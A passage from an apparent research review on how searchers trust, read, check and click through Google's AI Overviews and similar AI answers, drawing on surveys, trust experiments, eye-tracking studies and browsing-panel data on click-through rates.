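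Gleason and colleagues came closer to measuring cause and effect. Between April and December 2020, before AI Overviews existed, they used a browser extension to record volunteers' browsing. After removing searches for a particular website and searches that users immediately rephrased, they had 477,485 results pages from 1,756 people. They paired very similar queries, one with an answer box at the top of the results page and the other with an ordinary link, and adjusted for remaining differences such as topic and whether the person had clicked on the previous page.

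| Item at the top | Raw difference in the share of pages with a click | Difference after matching | Extra time before the next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer (such as a definition or a stock price) | −37 points | −12.1 points | 10.9 seconds |
| Featured snippet | −10 points | −6.5 points | 3.7 seconds |

For comparison, people clicked on something on 52.5% of all the pages. The raw and matched figures differ because two-thirds of the apparent effect of direct answers came from the kind of query that brings them up, so simple comparisons can mislead. Someone who types "define retrench" is unlikely to open many pages whatever the search engine displays.

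The matched estimate for direct answers rests on only 345 pairs, and its margin of error runs from 7 to 17 points. The pairs also cover queries for which Google sometimes showed an answer and sometimes didn't, so the effect could differ for queries that always get one. Even so, both types of box clearly reduced clicks. Supporters of the view would predict this, but people who trust the top answer too much would also click less. Distinguishing between these explanations requires judging whether skipping the visit was a good decision.

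### When a check is worth its cost

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people who follow a wrong AI are often weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, rather than showing a fixed flaw in human thinking. In five studies with 731 participants, most of whom used a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze, overreliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money on offer.

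Applied to search, the rule is to check an answer when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on the error, and C is the cost of checking. Multiplying p by d gives the chance of catching an error. All the numbers in this example are invented, and time is worth $20 an hour:

| | Trivia question | Drug dose |
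|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong (p) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a check reveals the error (d) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from acting on the error (L) | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit of checking (p × d × L) | $0.045 | $90 |
| Cost of checking (C) | $0.17 (30 seconds) | $1.67 (5 minutes) |
| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 37% | 0.04% |

The trivia answer is five times as likely to be wrong as the dose answer, but checking it would waste time. The dose is worth checking unless the searcher is sure that fewer than about one in 2,700 such answers are wrong. A low overall rate of checking could therefore be sensible if most searches resemble the trivia question.

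This works only if people have a rough idea of p. If the person looking up the dose believes that AI answers are wrong once in 10,000 times, a check seems worth only $0.45, and they will skip it even though it was worth $90. An average error rate, such as the roughly one in ten claims that Xu and colleagues could not match to a cited source, is only a start, because people need to know the risk for the question at hand. People also learn about errors mainly when they check or when something goes wrong, so someone who never checks trivia may believe wrong answers for years and conclude that the system is very reliable. Occasionally checking a trivial answer has some value because it tests the source, and the formula leaves this out.

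People also need to know the stakes, and sometimes they are searching partly to find them out. A cook who asks how to wash a pizza stone may not realise that a soaked stone can crack in a hot oven. Someone who asks whether two medicines go together may think the question is routine because they have never heard of a dangerous interaction. If the answer leaves out the danger, neither person has a reason to check it.

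Skitka's flight-simulator experiment is harder for the cost-benefit account to explain. The students underestimated the aid and could check it at a glance, so by the formula they should have checked too much, but they checked too little. However, their mistakes had no real consequences, and they were busy with another task. The account probably describes people best when they consider whether to check. Often they don't consider it, and automation bias probably describes those cases better.

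### How much time an answer saves

The strongest evidence that AI answers save time comes from experiments with chat-style search tools. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to research and compare products using a tool built on a language model or a traditional search engine. People with the AI tool finished faster, used fewer queries and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. For routine comparisons, then, a good answer replaced some of the reading without reducing accuracy.

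A box above ordinary links may not save as much. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were no more satisfied with overviews than without them. Gleason and colleagues did not measure the total time people spent finding an answer, but their figures allow a rough calculation. A direct answer added 10.9 seconds on the results page and prevented a click on about 12 pages in 100, so each avoided visit would have to take more than about 90 seconds for the average searcher to save time. For a featured snippet, the threshold is just under a minute.

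Those thresholds are probably too high. The researchers timed each results page until the person opened another page, up to a limit of five minutes, so a cook who read the answer and left to scrape the stone could be counted as reading for minutes. Even with lower thresholds, there is a tension in Google's case. If the lost visits were mostly bounces lasting a few seconds, skipping each one saved the user very little time. Large savings would require AI Overviews to replace longer visits too, which Google says people still make.

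### The cost to websites

The formula for checking counts only what the searcher gains and loses. A visit also benefits the website, which may earn money from advertising or subscriptions, or gain a reader who returns. ProMarket describes search as having relied for two decades on an exchange in which publishers supply the pages and search engines send them visitors. When someone correctly decides that a visit is unnecessary, the site that supplied the fact gets no visitor in return.

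The loss can be large even for plain facts. Gleason and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which McMahon and colleagues removed answer boxes and panels based on Wikipedia from people's results pages. The share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it depends on volunteers, and people who never visit it are unlikely to start editing it. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow have the same problem. If fewer people write and correct such pages, AI Overviews will have less to draw on, and people who want to check an answer will have fewer places to do it.

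Publishers can use Search Console to keep their content out of Google's AI features. But Wilson-Beales points out that a site that opts out risks losing the clicks it gets from those features, and only some of those readers may reach it through ordinary results instead. Google can also still answer the question using another site's page.

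## The view that people distrust AI answers and check when it matters

On this view, people who read an AI Overview first don't necessarily believe it. They know that AI makes mistakes, treat its answers as a rough guide, and look further when a mistake would hurt them. Someone might follow an overview about cleaning a pizza stone without checking it, but scroll past one about a drug dose to find a hospital's website. If most people search like this, putting an AI answer at the top does little harm on the searches that matter most.

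### People who scrolled past the overview

For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 people aged 19 to 80 search for health information in the summer and autumn of 2024. Everyone looked up whether St John's wort, a herbal remedy, treats depression, and researched a question of their own, such as whether to take statins. They first described how they would search, then used Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa in turn while thinking aloud.

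About a third of the participants commented on AI Overviews. Five said they skipped them, and most of those who read them had doubts, often because they saw no sources. One participant, looking up an unusual urine test result, remembered that Google's AI had once advised people to eat rocks and scrolled on. Another read the overview and then went through the results below it because "I just don't know it enough to trust it." None of the 27 reported ending a search at the overview.

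Participants also said they would compare more sources for a serious health concern than for a minor one. Although many doubted AI tools, 15 of the 27 said they used information from them if it helped them search further. For example, some typed keywords from ChatGPT into Google. Wardle and colleagues concluded that usefulness can outweigh trust, especially when people plan to check later.

This is the best evidence that some people discount an AI answer even when it comes first, but the setting encouraged them to check. The researchers recruited acquaintances, and about three-quarters of the participants had a degree. An interviewer sat with each of them and asked whether they trusted what they were reading. Someone who has agreed to explain how they judge health information is unlikely to stop at the first paragraph, even if they would at home. Google also didn't yet show sources prominently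 in its overviews, and the researchers expect that interviews held after it did would be very different.

About half of the participants said they trusted information from the AI tools when it matched something they had already seen or heard. This can be a sound check if the earlier source was independent, but it works less well if both accounts come from the same web page. People also tend to find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before, even if it is false.

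### What people say in surveys

Larger surveys find lukewarm trust in AI search answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Among those who had seen AI summaries, 6% said they trusted the information a lot, 47% had some trust in it, and 46% had little or none. Having some trust is reasonable, and not necessarily a sign of unusual caution, since Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages support about nine in ten claims in AI overviews.

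The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. In June and July 2025, half of those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week said they trusted such answers strongly or somewhat. Of the same group, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the links in those answers, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. In written comments, many people said they looked elsewhere when the subject was health or politics. These comments support the view, but they don't show how common such checking is.

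The survey also found that 46% of people who trusted AI answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of people who distrusted them. If distrust led people to verify, the distrustful group should click through more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more, or that they come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources match. Distrustful people may also ignore the AI answer and its links, and go straight to the organic results, as some of Wardle and colleagues' participants did. A question about links inside the answer would not measure that kind of checking.

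In a Morning Consult (2025) survey of 2,208 US adults, 10% said they "always only" refer to the AI summary, and another 18% said they usually do but sometimes scroll further down. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether people ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 60% said they did, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure (*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). Some of the 30% may scroll past the summaries because they are wary of them, but others may search too rarely to have noticed them.

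People seem more suspicious of AI as a source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, covers chatbots, which people choose to open. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the 2026 report found that 20% of people trusted news in AI answers, compared with 32% for news from search engines and 37% for news overall. Press Gazette reported that only 6% of people in the UK trusted AI answers.

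In the same report, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder reported that 4% of all respondents do so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines, but most respondents don't use chatbots for news. The 4% and 42% figures are consistent if about a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news, which is within the range of the national figures.

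### The same text with and without an AI label

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether people trust an answer less because AI wrote it. In March and April 2024, a few weeks before Google launched AI Overviews, they recruited 4,927 US adults whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the country's. Each participant read answers to nine queries. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the others included "how often do adults need vaccines". All the answers came from the trial version of AI Overviews.

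Li and Aral showed one group of 814 people the plain text and told them that AI had written it. They showed another group of 842 the same words in a box that looked like a featured snippet and told them that AI had not created the text. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and said whether they would share it with an interested friend. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

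Average trust was 0.043 points lower with the AI label, equivalent to one answer in every 23 losing a single point. Li and Aral describe the difference as significant, but it wasn't significant in a stricter test in their supplement. They randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times, and about 27% of these reassignments produced a gap at least as large. The main test seems to have treated nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people, which would make a small difference look more certain than it was.

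The effect on sharing is better supported. Willingness to share was 0.141 points lower with the AI label, a gap that appeared in only about 2% of the random shuffles. People may be a little more careful about sharing AI text than about believing it.

The label clearly lowered trust for only one of the nine queries, which asked about government policy to fight inflation. The answer wrongly recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. Perhaps the AI label led some people to read more critically and notice the error. With nine queries, though, one could stand out by chance.

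The comparison between these two groups measures the effect of the AI label, and its effect on trust was close to zero. Neither group had source links, so they had nothing on the page to check the answer against. Participants also saw no ranked results below the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people discount an AI answer placed above search results.

### Links, warnings and other people's ratings

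Li and Aral also gave four other groups AI-labelled answers with one feature added:

- Links to sources. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one.
- Coloured highlighting. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.
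- A line giving the percentage of users who found AI information on the topic helpful. The researchers drew the number at random, either from 65 to 95 or from 5 to 35.
- A short explanation, before the first answer, of how Google's AI search works and what its strengths and weaknesses are.

| Comparison | Change in trust (1–7 scale) | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links, compared with a plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
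| One bad link, compared with all links valid | −0.021 (could be chance) | −0.008 (could be chance) |
| Highlighting, compared with a plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only orange, compared with both colours | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Low helpfulness percentage, compared with high | −0.213 | −0.286 |
| Explanation, compared with a plain AI answer | −0.011 (could be chance) | +0.011 (could be chance) |

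The result for links counts against the idea that wary people check. Links raised trust whether or not they all worked, and by about twice as much as the AI label lowered it. A careful reader would open a link before trusting the answer more because of it. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology.

Participants could easily have missed the bad links, however. Each affected answer had only one bad link, so someone who opened a different one would have found a real source. Participants shown links made about 0.33 more clicks per answer than those shown none, which suggests they opened roughly one link for every three answers. The experiment therefore shows that participants rarely discovered the bad links, but not how they would have reacted if they had. A broken link also doesn't make the text above it false.

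The highlighting results support the view better, because people trusted answers less when the page marked weak spots. But they also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain AI text. They may have dismissed the doubtful answers instead of investigating them, although they had little to investigate without links. Li and Aral write that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw green highlighting alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a high-confidence signal.

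The researchers chose the helpfulness percentages at random, so the percentages were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Yet the difference between a low and a high percentage changed trust about five times as much as the AI label did. People were willing to revise their opinion of an AI answer, even on the basis of a random number.

Li and Aral also found that people who trusted the AI answers more spent less time on them, with each additional point of trust associated with 1.1 fewer seconds per answer, out of roughly 50 seconds. This fits the idea that doubt makes people read more carefully, but the relationship is very weak, as trust accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in time. The recorded time also included filling in ratings. People who trusted the answers more also clicked slightly more, as in the Reuters Institute's survey.

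### Whether the wariness will last

Some of the distrust in these studies may come from unfamiliarity. The participant in Wardle and colleagues' study who didn't know the overviews well enough to trust them had encountered them within months of their launch. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who often used generative AI trusted its answers more than people who rarely or never did. Frequent use may have built that trust, or people who already trusted AI may have used it more.

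People have since had many more chances to become familiar with AI Overviews. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same queries in late 2024 and again in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that returned an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Both figures are higher than they would be for ordinary searches, because about two-thirds of the queries were questions. But a change in what people searched for can't explain the increase, since the queries were the same both times.

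Overviews also became more common on subjects where a mistake could be serious. Google showed them for 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only half of those Covid answers displayed references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. Someone who wanted to check a Covid answer would often have had to find a source on their own.

Aral and colleagues repeat the earlier finding about links but did not run a new trust experiment. They call for randomised trials to test whether AI search makes people verify less. In the meantime, they recommend a "two-click rule", under which people open at least two primary sources before acting on an AI answer about health, money, law or civic matters. People who already check when it matters would not need this rule, but nobody has yet measured how many do.

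### Why stated trust and behaviour differ

Surveys often measure opinions of AI in general rather than trust in the particular answer a searcher is reading. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The Next Web (2026) reported that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. A cook can share both opinions and still believe an AI answer about pizza stones, because it sounds right and has nothing to do with how technology companies behave.

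The size of the gap depends heavily on what people are asked. In the Digital News Report, trust in AI answers was 17 percentage points lower than trust in news overall. When Li and Aral's participants rated specific paragraphs, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.043 points on a seven-point scale. The two studies differ in subject and sample, but the contrast suggests that much of people's distrust of AI disappears once they are reading a plausible answer. Some people may also not recognize AI answers when they see them. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 19% couldn't say whether they had seen an AI search answer in the past week.

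People also like to appear careful, and this *social desirability bias* probably leads them to overstate to interviewers how often they check. Memory may add to the problem, since people more easily recall one search that took an hour than dozens that took seconds. The Reuters Institute warns about both problems, though it considers its click-through figures broadly in line with browsing records.

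A rough calculation suggests a larger gap between how often people say they click on sources and how often they do. If people who said "always" or "often" clicked on a source after half of the AI answers they saw, people who said "sometimes" clicked after one in five, and everyone else never clicked, the average would be about 24% of answers. But in Pew's browsing records from March 2025, which Aral and colleagues cite, people clicked on an ordinary result in only 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, and they clicked on the summary's own sources even less often. The records cover only the United States, and people who search most may click least, but these factors would need to have a large effect to explain the gap.

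Even honest survey responses about trust may not predict whether people check AI answers, because checking takes effort. Someone who distrusts AI answers because they think one in five is wrong still has little reason to spend several minutes checking a film's release date. Someone who trusts them because they think only one in a hundred is wrong may still check a drug dose.

Serious answers also often take more effort to check. A glance at the search previews can provide a second opinion on whether to use soap on a pizza stone, but checking whether two medicines interact may require finding and understanding a technical page. People who intend to check important answers may therefore give up when they most need to check.

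## Where people look when an AI answer comes first

Checking an AI answer requires at least looking at something other than the answer. Eye-tracking can test whether people who say they check do look elsewhere, but few studies have used it on AI Overviews. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, found no earlier laboratory eye-tracking studies of results pages with an AI answer above the links. Later that year, Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues (2026) presented another study of AI Overviews, *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results*.

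### How eye-tracking works on a results page

An eye tracker films the eyes and uses light reflected from the cornea to calculate where a person is looking on the screen. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so reading a line of text takes several fixations (brief pauses of the eye). Researchers draw boxes called *areas of interest* around parts of the page, such as the AI Overview and each organic result, and add up the fixation time in each box.

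The *page fold* is the line below which users must scroll to see more, so links below it can easily go unseen.

Long looks are hard to interpret, because someone who spends half a minute on an AI Overview may be absorbing it, struggling with it or doubting it. In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants and found no general pattern in how people look at AI-generated material. When the studies had other evidence of what long looks meant, it more often pointed to difficulty, uncertainty or checking than to preference.

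### Ten searches in a Melbourne laboratory

In November and December 2025, Allawati and colleagues tested 36 people at RMIT University. Each person did ten tasks, and each task began with a short story that gave them a reason to search. In one story, a regular donor wonders how much the average American gives to charity each year. Participants then clicked a link that ran a ready-made query and saw a copy of a Google results page, with an AI Overview above ten organic results. They could open the results and take as long as they liked, but they couldn't change the query. The researcher left the room because people in pilot sessions had taken longer when the researcher stayed.

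Participants spent an average of about 27 seconds per page looking at the AI Overview and 15 seconds looking at all ten organic results, even though the results had 2.8 times as many words. Viewing time per word was 170 milliseconds for the overview, 99.5 for the first result, 70 for the second and 34 for all ten results combined.

The word counts include words that nobody looked at, so these figures are not reading speeds. The low figure for the list mostly means that people skipped much of it. The figures for lower results probably overstate how much attention those results got. Every individual result has a higher figure than the list as a whole, which suggests that the averages for single results leave out people or pages with no fixations on that result. This omission should matter least for the first result, so its comparison with the overview is the most reliable.

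Participants looked above the fold for roughly 34 seconds per page and below it for 8. Most of the time above the fold went to the overview. On average, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling, and the overviews were probably small enough to fit in that space. If they did, participants spent slightly longer on links they had to scroll to (8 seconds) than on links they could see at once (about 7 seconds).

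Fifteen seconds is enough time to compare the overview with a few previews, but participants may have used it for something else. They tended to look at the links for longer on pages whose results they rated as less relevant, so they probably spent some of that time searching further rather than checking the overview.

The researchers also sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking they required:

| Type of task | Time on the AI Overview | Time on the organic results |
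|---|---|---|
| Remembering (finding a fact) | 32.9 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Understanding (interpreting and summarising) | 25.9 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| Analysing (breaking a subject into parts) | 26.0 seconds | 14.1 seconds |

For understanding tasks, the gap between the overview and the links was small enough that it could have been due to chance. If people checked more as tasks became harder, they would have spent the most time on the links for analysing tasks, but they didn't. However, the three task types had different numbers of tasks and overviews of different lengths. A long overview on a factual question would produce the same pattern whatever people thought of it.

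### What the participants said about trust

At the end, 33 participants wrote whether they trusted the overviews or the traditional results more. Fifteen chose the results, 12 chose the overviews, and 6 gave mixed answers or saw no difference. When asked which was more useful, 15 chose the overviews and 12 chose the results.

Some people distrusted the overviews because no person had written them, and others because they worried about invented facts or missing context. Nearly everyone who found the AI more trustworthy mentioned its convenience, though convenience is not a good reason to believe an answer. Eight people said AI summaries need to be checked. One of them trusted the AI more but wrote, "I do double-check with the traditional search results".

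More than eight of the 33 people may have checked, because the question was about trust and they could have compared sources without mentioning it. Some of the eight may also approve of checking more than they do it. Allawati and colleagues did not compare the eye movements of people who trusted the AI with those of people who didn't, so the experiment can't show whether doubt led anyone to look further.

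Four participants complained that the AI gave no sources. Google's overviews included links, but the researchers removed them because they caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment. Removing them probably made the overviews seem less trustworthy than the originals. It also meant that anyone who wanted to check an answer had to use the organic results, which may have increased the time spent on them.

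The participants were not typical searchers either. About three-quarters were 28 or younger, all had a degree, and 26 of the 36 had a master's or doctorate. The researchers left out health and politics to avoid causing discomfort, so the experiment provides little evidence about searches where a mistake could be serious.

### Whether the links lost attention

Every page in the Melbourne experiment had an AI Overview at the top, so the experiment can't show where the same people would have looked without one. Allawati and colleagues instead compared their results with those of an experiment by Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, reported in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (2020).

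Wu and colleagues asked 30 people to answer 20 questions, such as "what are the largest cities in Australia?", using Google results saved in October 2019. Six people saw only the ten links. Twelve also saw a short passage above them, useful for half the questions and useless for the rest. The other twelve could click through five passages in a box above the links.

The table compares the two experiments. The times for the first result are rough, since they come from multiplying its share by the total viewing time.

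| | Links only (Wu and colleagues) | One useful answer (Wu and colleagues) | AI Overview (Allawati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing on the answer | none | 50% | 59% |
| Share on the first result | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Time on the answer | none | 9.5 seconds | 27.3 seconds |
| Time on the first result | about 4 seconds | about 4 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| Time on all ten results | 12.5 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 14.8 seconds |

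The first result seems to have lost no viewing time in seconds when an AI Overview appeared, although its share of viewing time fell. Allawati and colleagues suggest that the Overview in effect moves the first result down to fourth or fifth place, because results in those places had 11% and 7% of viewing time when there were only links. But a result's share falls whenever people spend longer on another item, even if they look at the result for just as long as before.

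That conclusion is also weak, because the two experiments differed in much more than the item at the top of the page. They used different people, tasks and search results, and the pages were more than five years apart. Wu and colleagues' answers averaged about 55 words, while the figures from Melbourne imply overviews of about 160 words. The links-only group had six people, so one or two slow readers could have changed its averages. A convincing test would show similar people the same pages with and without the overview.

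Wu and colleagues compared searches with and without a useful AI answer, although each person saw only one type of page. People looked at 5.2 results on average with the answer and 6.2 without it. The answer reduced reading of websites more than scanning of previews. Viewing time on the pages people opened fell from 51 to 32 seconds, and the share of searches in which they opened nothing rose from under 2% to 14%.

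When the answer was useless, people opened nothing in six of 120 searches (5%), compared with two searches in the links-only group. Wu and colleagues thought this might mean that users sometimes trusted the answer box too much. However, the counts are small, and some of those people may have found what they needed in the previews.

When the page had an answer, upward eye movements made up a smaller share of the movements between items. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as saved effort. People who want to compare a preview with the answer will probably glance back up at the answer, so the smaller share gives no sign of more comparison. However, the measure combined returns to the answer with returns to higher links.

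By contrast, the people who saw five passages read all five in about half of their searches. When the first was useless, they tended to try the others before moving to the links. They were willing to look for a second opinion, but mostly within the box. Reading more of an AI Overview is a poorer check because it combines its sources into one account, whereas passages from different pages can disagree with one another.

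### Whether position alone attracts the eye

Advertisements have long appeared above organic results, so they offer a way to separate the effects of position and content. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Random*, Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell varied whether advertisements were relevant to the search. People paid more attention to relevant ones. When quality changed unpredictably from task to task, they paid little attention to any advertisements, even the good ones. Allawati and colleagues note that the first organic result got the most attention in this experiment, even though advertisements appeared above it. They suspect their own participants looked at the overviews out of interest, and not just because of the overviews' position.

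People still seem to look first at items placed high on the page, but the content and their past experience with similar items help decide whether they keep reading. In an older industry study of Microsoft's search page, described in Search Engine Land's *The “Slums” Of Search*, people looked first at the top advertisements in 86.7% of sessions but stayed to scan them in only 55%. The peer-reviewed *Text Advertising Blindness* found that people missed information in text advertisements more often when the advertisements were on the right of the page than when they were at the top.

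Direct answers fit this account only partly. Wu and colleagues' participants spent 9.5 seconds on useful answers and 6.5 on useless ones in the same position, so the content affected how long they looked. But they looked at the answer on every page, even though half the answers were useless and the order was random. By contrast, unpredictable quality had discouraged people from looking at advertisements. Perhaps people expect an advertisement to serve the advertiser and an answer box to serve them, or perhaps 20 tasks were too few for participants to learn to skip the answers.

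To measure the effect of an AI overview's position, researchers would need to show the same overview in different places on the page. *AdSight* (2025) did something similar with advertisements, placing them at the top or bottom of the list, or to the left or right, while tracking the eyes of 47 people. Allawati and colleagues always put the overview first and leave other positions for future work.

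### Whether people look at the sources of an AI answer

In *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, Cho and Lim (2026) kept the source links that the Melbourne experiment had to remove. They showed 23 university students in South Korea four simulated chatbot answers, each for one minute and with the sources in a different place. The students saw no organic search results, but one layout put the sources in a side panel, similar to how Google showed them beside desktop overviews in 2025.

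| Where the sources appeared | Average time before the first look | Share of viewing time on sources |
|---|---|---|
| Cards above the answer | 1.0 seconds | 20% |
| Small labels at the ends of sentences | 7.3 seconds | 10% |
| Panel beside the answer | 11.2 seconds | 23% |
| Bare web addresses below each part | 15.7 seconds | 9% |

Every student looked at the sources at least once on every screen, but spent less than a quarter of their viewing time there. Cho and Lim had given the students a reason to look at the sources by asking them to choose the topic with the best-supported answer for a university presentation. People searching at home without such instructions would probably look at sources less.

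Looking at sources also didn't mean the students were verifying the answer. They glanced at the sentence-end labels about 11 times per screen, for less than half a second each time, which is long enough to recognise a familiar website but not to compare a claim with it. The cards were easy to find, but one student asked, "which line corresponds to which card?" Cho and Lim suspect that during some of the long looks at the panel, students were trying to match sources to sentences.

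In interviews, all 23 students said the way an answer presents its sources influenced their trust, but their trust ratings for each screen did not differ detectably between layouts. With so few students and only one question about trust per screen, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Each layout was also paired with a different topic. Students were slowest to find sources on the first screen they saw, whatever its layout, and 11 of them saw the side panel first. Without those 11, the average time to notice the panel fell to about 5 seconds, so it is uncertain whether the panel ranks between the labels and the web addresses in how quickly students notice it.

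### Cursor records and phones

Industry researchers have studied more searches but measured attention less directly. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* analysed cursor movements and scrolling in US search sessions from February and March 2026. Users stayed on the results page longer when it had an AI Overview. This is consistent with the laboratory findings, but overviews appear more often for complex questions, which might keep people on the page anyway. Users can also leave the cursor on the overview while they read the links below.

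Another industry study, by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk, followed 70 users through eight search tasks. According to PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025), the users spent about 31 seconds on an overview, close to the 27 seconds in Melbourne, but most read only the top third. If that is typical, the order of information in an overview matters as well as its accuracy. A cook might read the cleaning steps but miss a warning at the end to let the stone cool first.

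In the same study, the click rate for links inside the overview was 19% on phones and 7.4% on desktops, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior by sharply reducing clicks*. The higher rate on phones is surprising because phones at the time often hid the sources until the user tapped "Show more". The study had only 70 participants, so the difference could partly reflect who used which device.

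The studies by Allawati, Wu and Cho and their colleagues all used desktop screens, so their results may not apply to phones. On a phone, an overview can fill the whole screen and push every organic result out of view. Desktop users who aren't trying to check the overview may still notice a preview that contradicts it, but phone users would have to scroll to see that preview.

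## What happens to clicks when the AI answer is removed

Browsing records can cover the ordinary searches of far more people than eye-tracking studies, which involve a few dozen people who know they are being watched.

### Clicks in Pew's browsing panel

Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The panelists visited Google results pages 91,121 times, for 68,879 distinct queries. Pew Research Center reported that 58% of them ran at least one search that produced an AI Overview. The table shows what panelists did after searching.

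| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the overview | 1% | none to click |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. The figures are shares of visits to results pages. One query could account for several visits, so the figures are lower than the share of searches that led to a click.

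Queries that bring up an overview differ from those that don't, so Chapekis and colleagues used a regression to adjust for each query's length, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The regression also accounted for some people clicking more than others. After these adjustments, the odds of clicking on a result (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) were about half as high on pages with an overview as on pages without one, and the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. Differences between people were larger. Someone whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

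Those two figures describe short queries that aren't questions. For a ten-word question such as "how do I clean a pizza stone with burnt cheese", the regression implies that an overview is associated with about 20% lower odds of clicking and about 30% higher odds of ending the session. Some of the weakening relative to short queries could be chance. But people who ask questions were also more likely to end their session when there was no overview, so less of their tendency to stop can be attributed to the overview.

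Three features can't fully capture what people want from a search. "Pizza stone size" and "pizza stone reviews" are both three words long, but the first is a search for a fact and the second is a search for a website. If Google shows overviews more often for the first type, clicks will be lower on those pages even if the overviews have no effect. Chapekis and colleagues therefore make no claim about cause.

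Running the searches again in April could also have introduced errors. If Google had started showing an overview for a query by then, the researchers would have counted a visit without an overview as a visit with one, making the two groups look more alike than they were. If a result had dropped off the page, a click on it would have counted as leaving for another site. Counting only the first three sources in each overview probably makes the 1% figure too low.

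PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* quotes a Google spokesperson who rejected the study, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that didn't represent Search traffic. The study's panel does cover only Americans, and the April collection is a real weakness. But Chapekis and colleagues drew participants from a panel that recruits by home address, so their sample is more typical of the US public than the volunteers in most browsing studies.

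### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen hid overviews from people at random to control for differences in queries. They began recruiting in January 2026 through Prolific, a paid-survey site. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 entered the experiment. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and have enough recent browsing to show that they didn't use the computer just for surveys. The researchers excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google.

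Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded searches, clicks and visits for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374 others, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Few people seemed to notice that the overviews were hidden. The results page took 2.02 seconds to load with the overview hidden and 1.97 seconds without any change. Over 95% of people in each of these two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no difference or weren't sure. According to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Google, Sen knew of only one participant who had guessed that the study was about AI Overviews. People are therefore unlikely to have clicked more just to please the researchers.

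In their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned for about 1,500 participants and estimated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. Falling short of 1,500 therefore matters little for the main result, but more for comparisons between types of people.

The extension could detect when Google had produced an overview, even if it then hid it, so the researchers could compare searches that produced overviews in both groups. These made up 43% of searches in the group that saw the overviews and 41% in the group that didn't. The other searches served as a placebo check, because nothing on those pages had changed and the two groups should have clicked about equally often.

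### How far clicks fell

The April 2026 draft covers 70,132 searches by these two groups. A click here means a visit to an outside website through any unpaid link on the page, including links in the overview.

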